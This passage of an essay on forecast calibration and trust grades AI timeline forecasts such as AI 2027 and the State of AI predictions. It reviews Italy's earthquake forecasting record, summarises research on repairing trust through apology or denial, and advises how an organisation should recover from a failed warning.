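The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right (48%), 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Counting the partly right ones as half raises the success rate to 57%. The report is unusually open about its record, but a success rate alone doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster can raise it by choosing easier questions. And 48% would be excellent if each prediction had only a one in three chance of coming true.

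The AI Futures Project's grading of AI 2027 is a more useful example to copy. It compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimates that progress on the measurable items was about 65% as fast as predicted. The mean across individual predictions was higher, at 75%, and the median was 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. The project therefore reported the less flattering 65% as its main figure and published the other two alongside it.

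The grading also explains particular errors. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, not the predicted 85%. The AI Futures Project had also overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, corrected this measurement error. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the trial had not come out when they wrote the scenario.

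Nine months later the same group thought that AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario, so the 65% grade in February was a poor reason to dismiss the forecast. But the November revision may be an overreaction, since it relied heavily on one redacted report and the authors warned that they had written it quickly. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

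People can grade their own forecasts too kindly, so outside graders help. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The grader also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standards later.

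Italy's earthquake forecasts have had the most thorough test. A computer system divides the country into 8,993 squares and calculates the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more in each one over the coming week. It recalculates every midnight and after each tremor of magnitude 3.5 or more. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the system's first ten years, although only the forecasts from January 2013 to May 2020 were strictly made in advance. That period included 3,407 forecasts and 172 relevant earthquakes.

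The forecasts matched the earthquakes well overall, except during the destructive sequence that began near Amatrice in August 2016, when the system forecast too few. Instruments miss many small shocks just after a large one, and the system needs data on those small shocks to calculate what will follow. When Spassiani and colleagues left out one day after each of the six strongest shocks, the number of earthquakes fitted the forecasts again. That points to missing data as the cause, and they plan to add software that fills in the missing tremors. The explanation is only partly convincing, because leaving out those six days barely improved another check of calibration. The error also matters because people most need a forecast in the days after a large shock.

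Spassiani and colleagues also turned the probabilities into alarms, raising one whenever the chance of an earthquake in a given square and week was above about 1 in 36,000. The alarms covered 24% of all squares and weeks and caught 95% of those with an earthquake. There were more than 4,300 false alarms for each correct one. Anyone who judged the system by its false alarm ratio would think it useless, though its probabilities were mostly sound.

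As of 2023, hardly any of this could have improved public trust, because the public could not see the forecasts and only the Major Risks Commission received them regularly. Spassiani and colleagues say that Italian law leaves scientists' responsibilities unclear, which is still a serious obstacle after the L'Aquila trial. A laboratory that keeps a careful but private record of its forecasts will have the same problem with public trust when it needs people to believe it.

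### Apologies, denials and explanations

An apology works better for some failures than for others. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed people a recorded interview with a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Some heard that she had not known the rules, and others that she had broken them on purpose. Apologising restored more trust when she was accused of ignorance, and denying the accusation restored more when she was accused of dishonesty. This is probably because people forgive one mistake by a competent person but take a single dishonest act as proof of bad character. However, when later evidence showed that she was guilty, an apology would have been better than a denial.

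Trust is much harder to repair after deception than after unreliability. In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), people played repeated rounds of a game in which they could entrust money to a partner. Partners who had kept the money regained trust by behaving well for several rounds, and a promise to change sped this up. If the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour.

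Explaining a wrong call also helps, though it may win more trust than is warranted. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) gave people a computer aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in photographs. People who saw the aid make mistakes stopped trusting it, even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might go wrong. But an explanation also increased trust in aids that did not deserve it.

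The participants were strangers in laboratories, and a government deciding whether to believe an AI company has more information than they did. Still, people who warn about AI face the same two accusations, incompetence and dishonesty. If a warning failed because of a bad test, the holder should admit the mistake. If critics wrongly say the warning was marketing, the holder should deny it and show evidence, such as the internal estimate made at the time. A redacted report makes that denial hard to check.

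Questions about honesty are best dealt with before anything goes wrong. Mother Jones reports that METR disclosed that one co-author of its November report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work. Under a revised policy, someone in that position would now have to withdraw from the project. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Critics can still object to these ties, but they won't be able to say METR hid them.

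### Recovering from a failed warning

The holder should begin by withdrawing the warning as soon as the evidence for it has gone, even if the stated period has months left. The holder should tell everyone who received the warning that it has been withdrawn and which precautions they can now stop. If the period ended without the event, the holder need only say that the warning has expired.

An organisation whose warning didn't come true should say what it got wrong, as specifically as possible. An explanation such as "We counted a one-off jump as a trend" gives people a reason to believe the next analysis, which a general assurance such as "We take accuracy seriously" does not. If the organisation gave a 20% estimate that still looks sound, it should say so and not apologise, because an apology would teach the audience that every unfulfilled warning is a mistake. If it doesn't know why the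 warning failed, it should say that and give a date for an answer.

It should then release the record, including the original probability, the main evidence on both sides and any objections from its own staff. An outside reviewer can read any details too sensitive to publish and check whether the public account is fair. The record should include both successful and failed forecasts, since people will notice if some are left out.

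The holder should then change the method if the diagnosis calls for it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their reliance on METR's time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The holder should rerun any new method on old data before trusting it, because a method adjusted to explain the latest error may do worse on everything else.

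Frequent revisions to a forecast are a problem only if people can predict their direction, though they can look like indecision. In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the group had been reacting too slowly.

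Last, the holder should keep its next warning threshold where the evidence puts it. After a public embarrassment, people will want to wait for near certainty. The formula from earlier shows how small the adjustment should usually be. With B = 100, C = 5, K = 10 and M = 0, the threshold was 13.6% when everyone acted on a warning. Suppose the false alarm lowers the chance that the audience acts to 90%. The threshold becomes

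(0.9 × 5 + 10) / (0.9 × 100 + 10) = 14.5%

After one false alarm, the threshold for warning rises by less than one percentage point. If the false alarm came from a faulty test, the holder should assign a lower probability when that test is positive and leave the threshold alone. A holder who waits for a 50% probability before warning again will stay silent about many threats it should have mentioned, and its audience will have no way of knowing.
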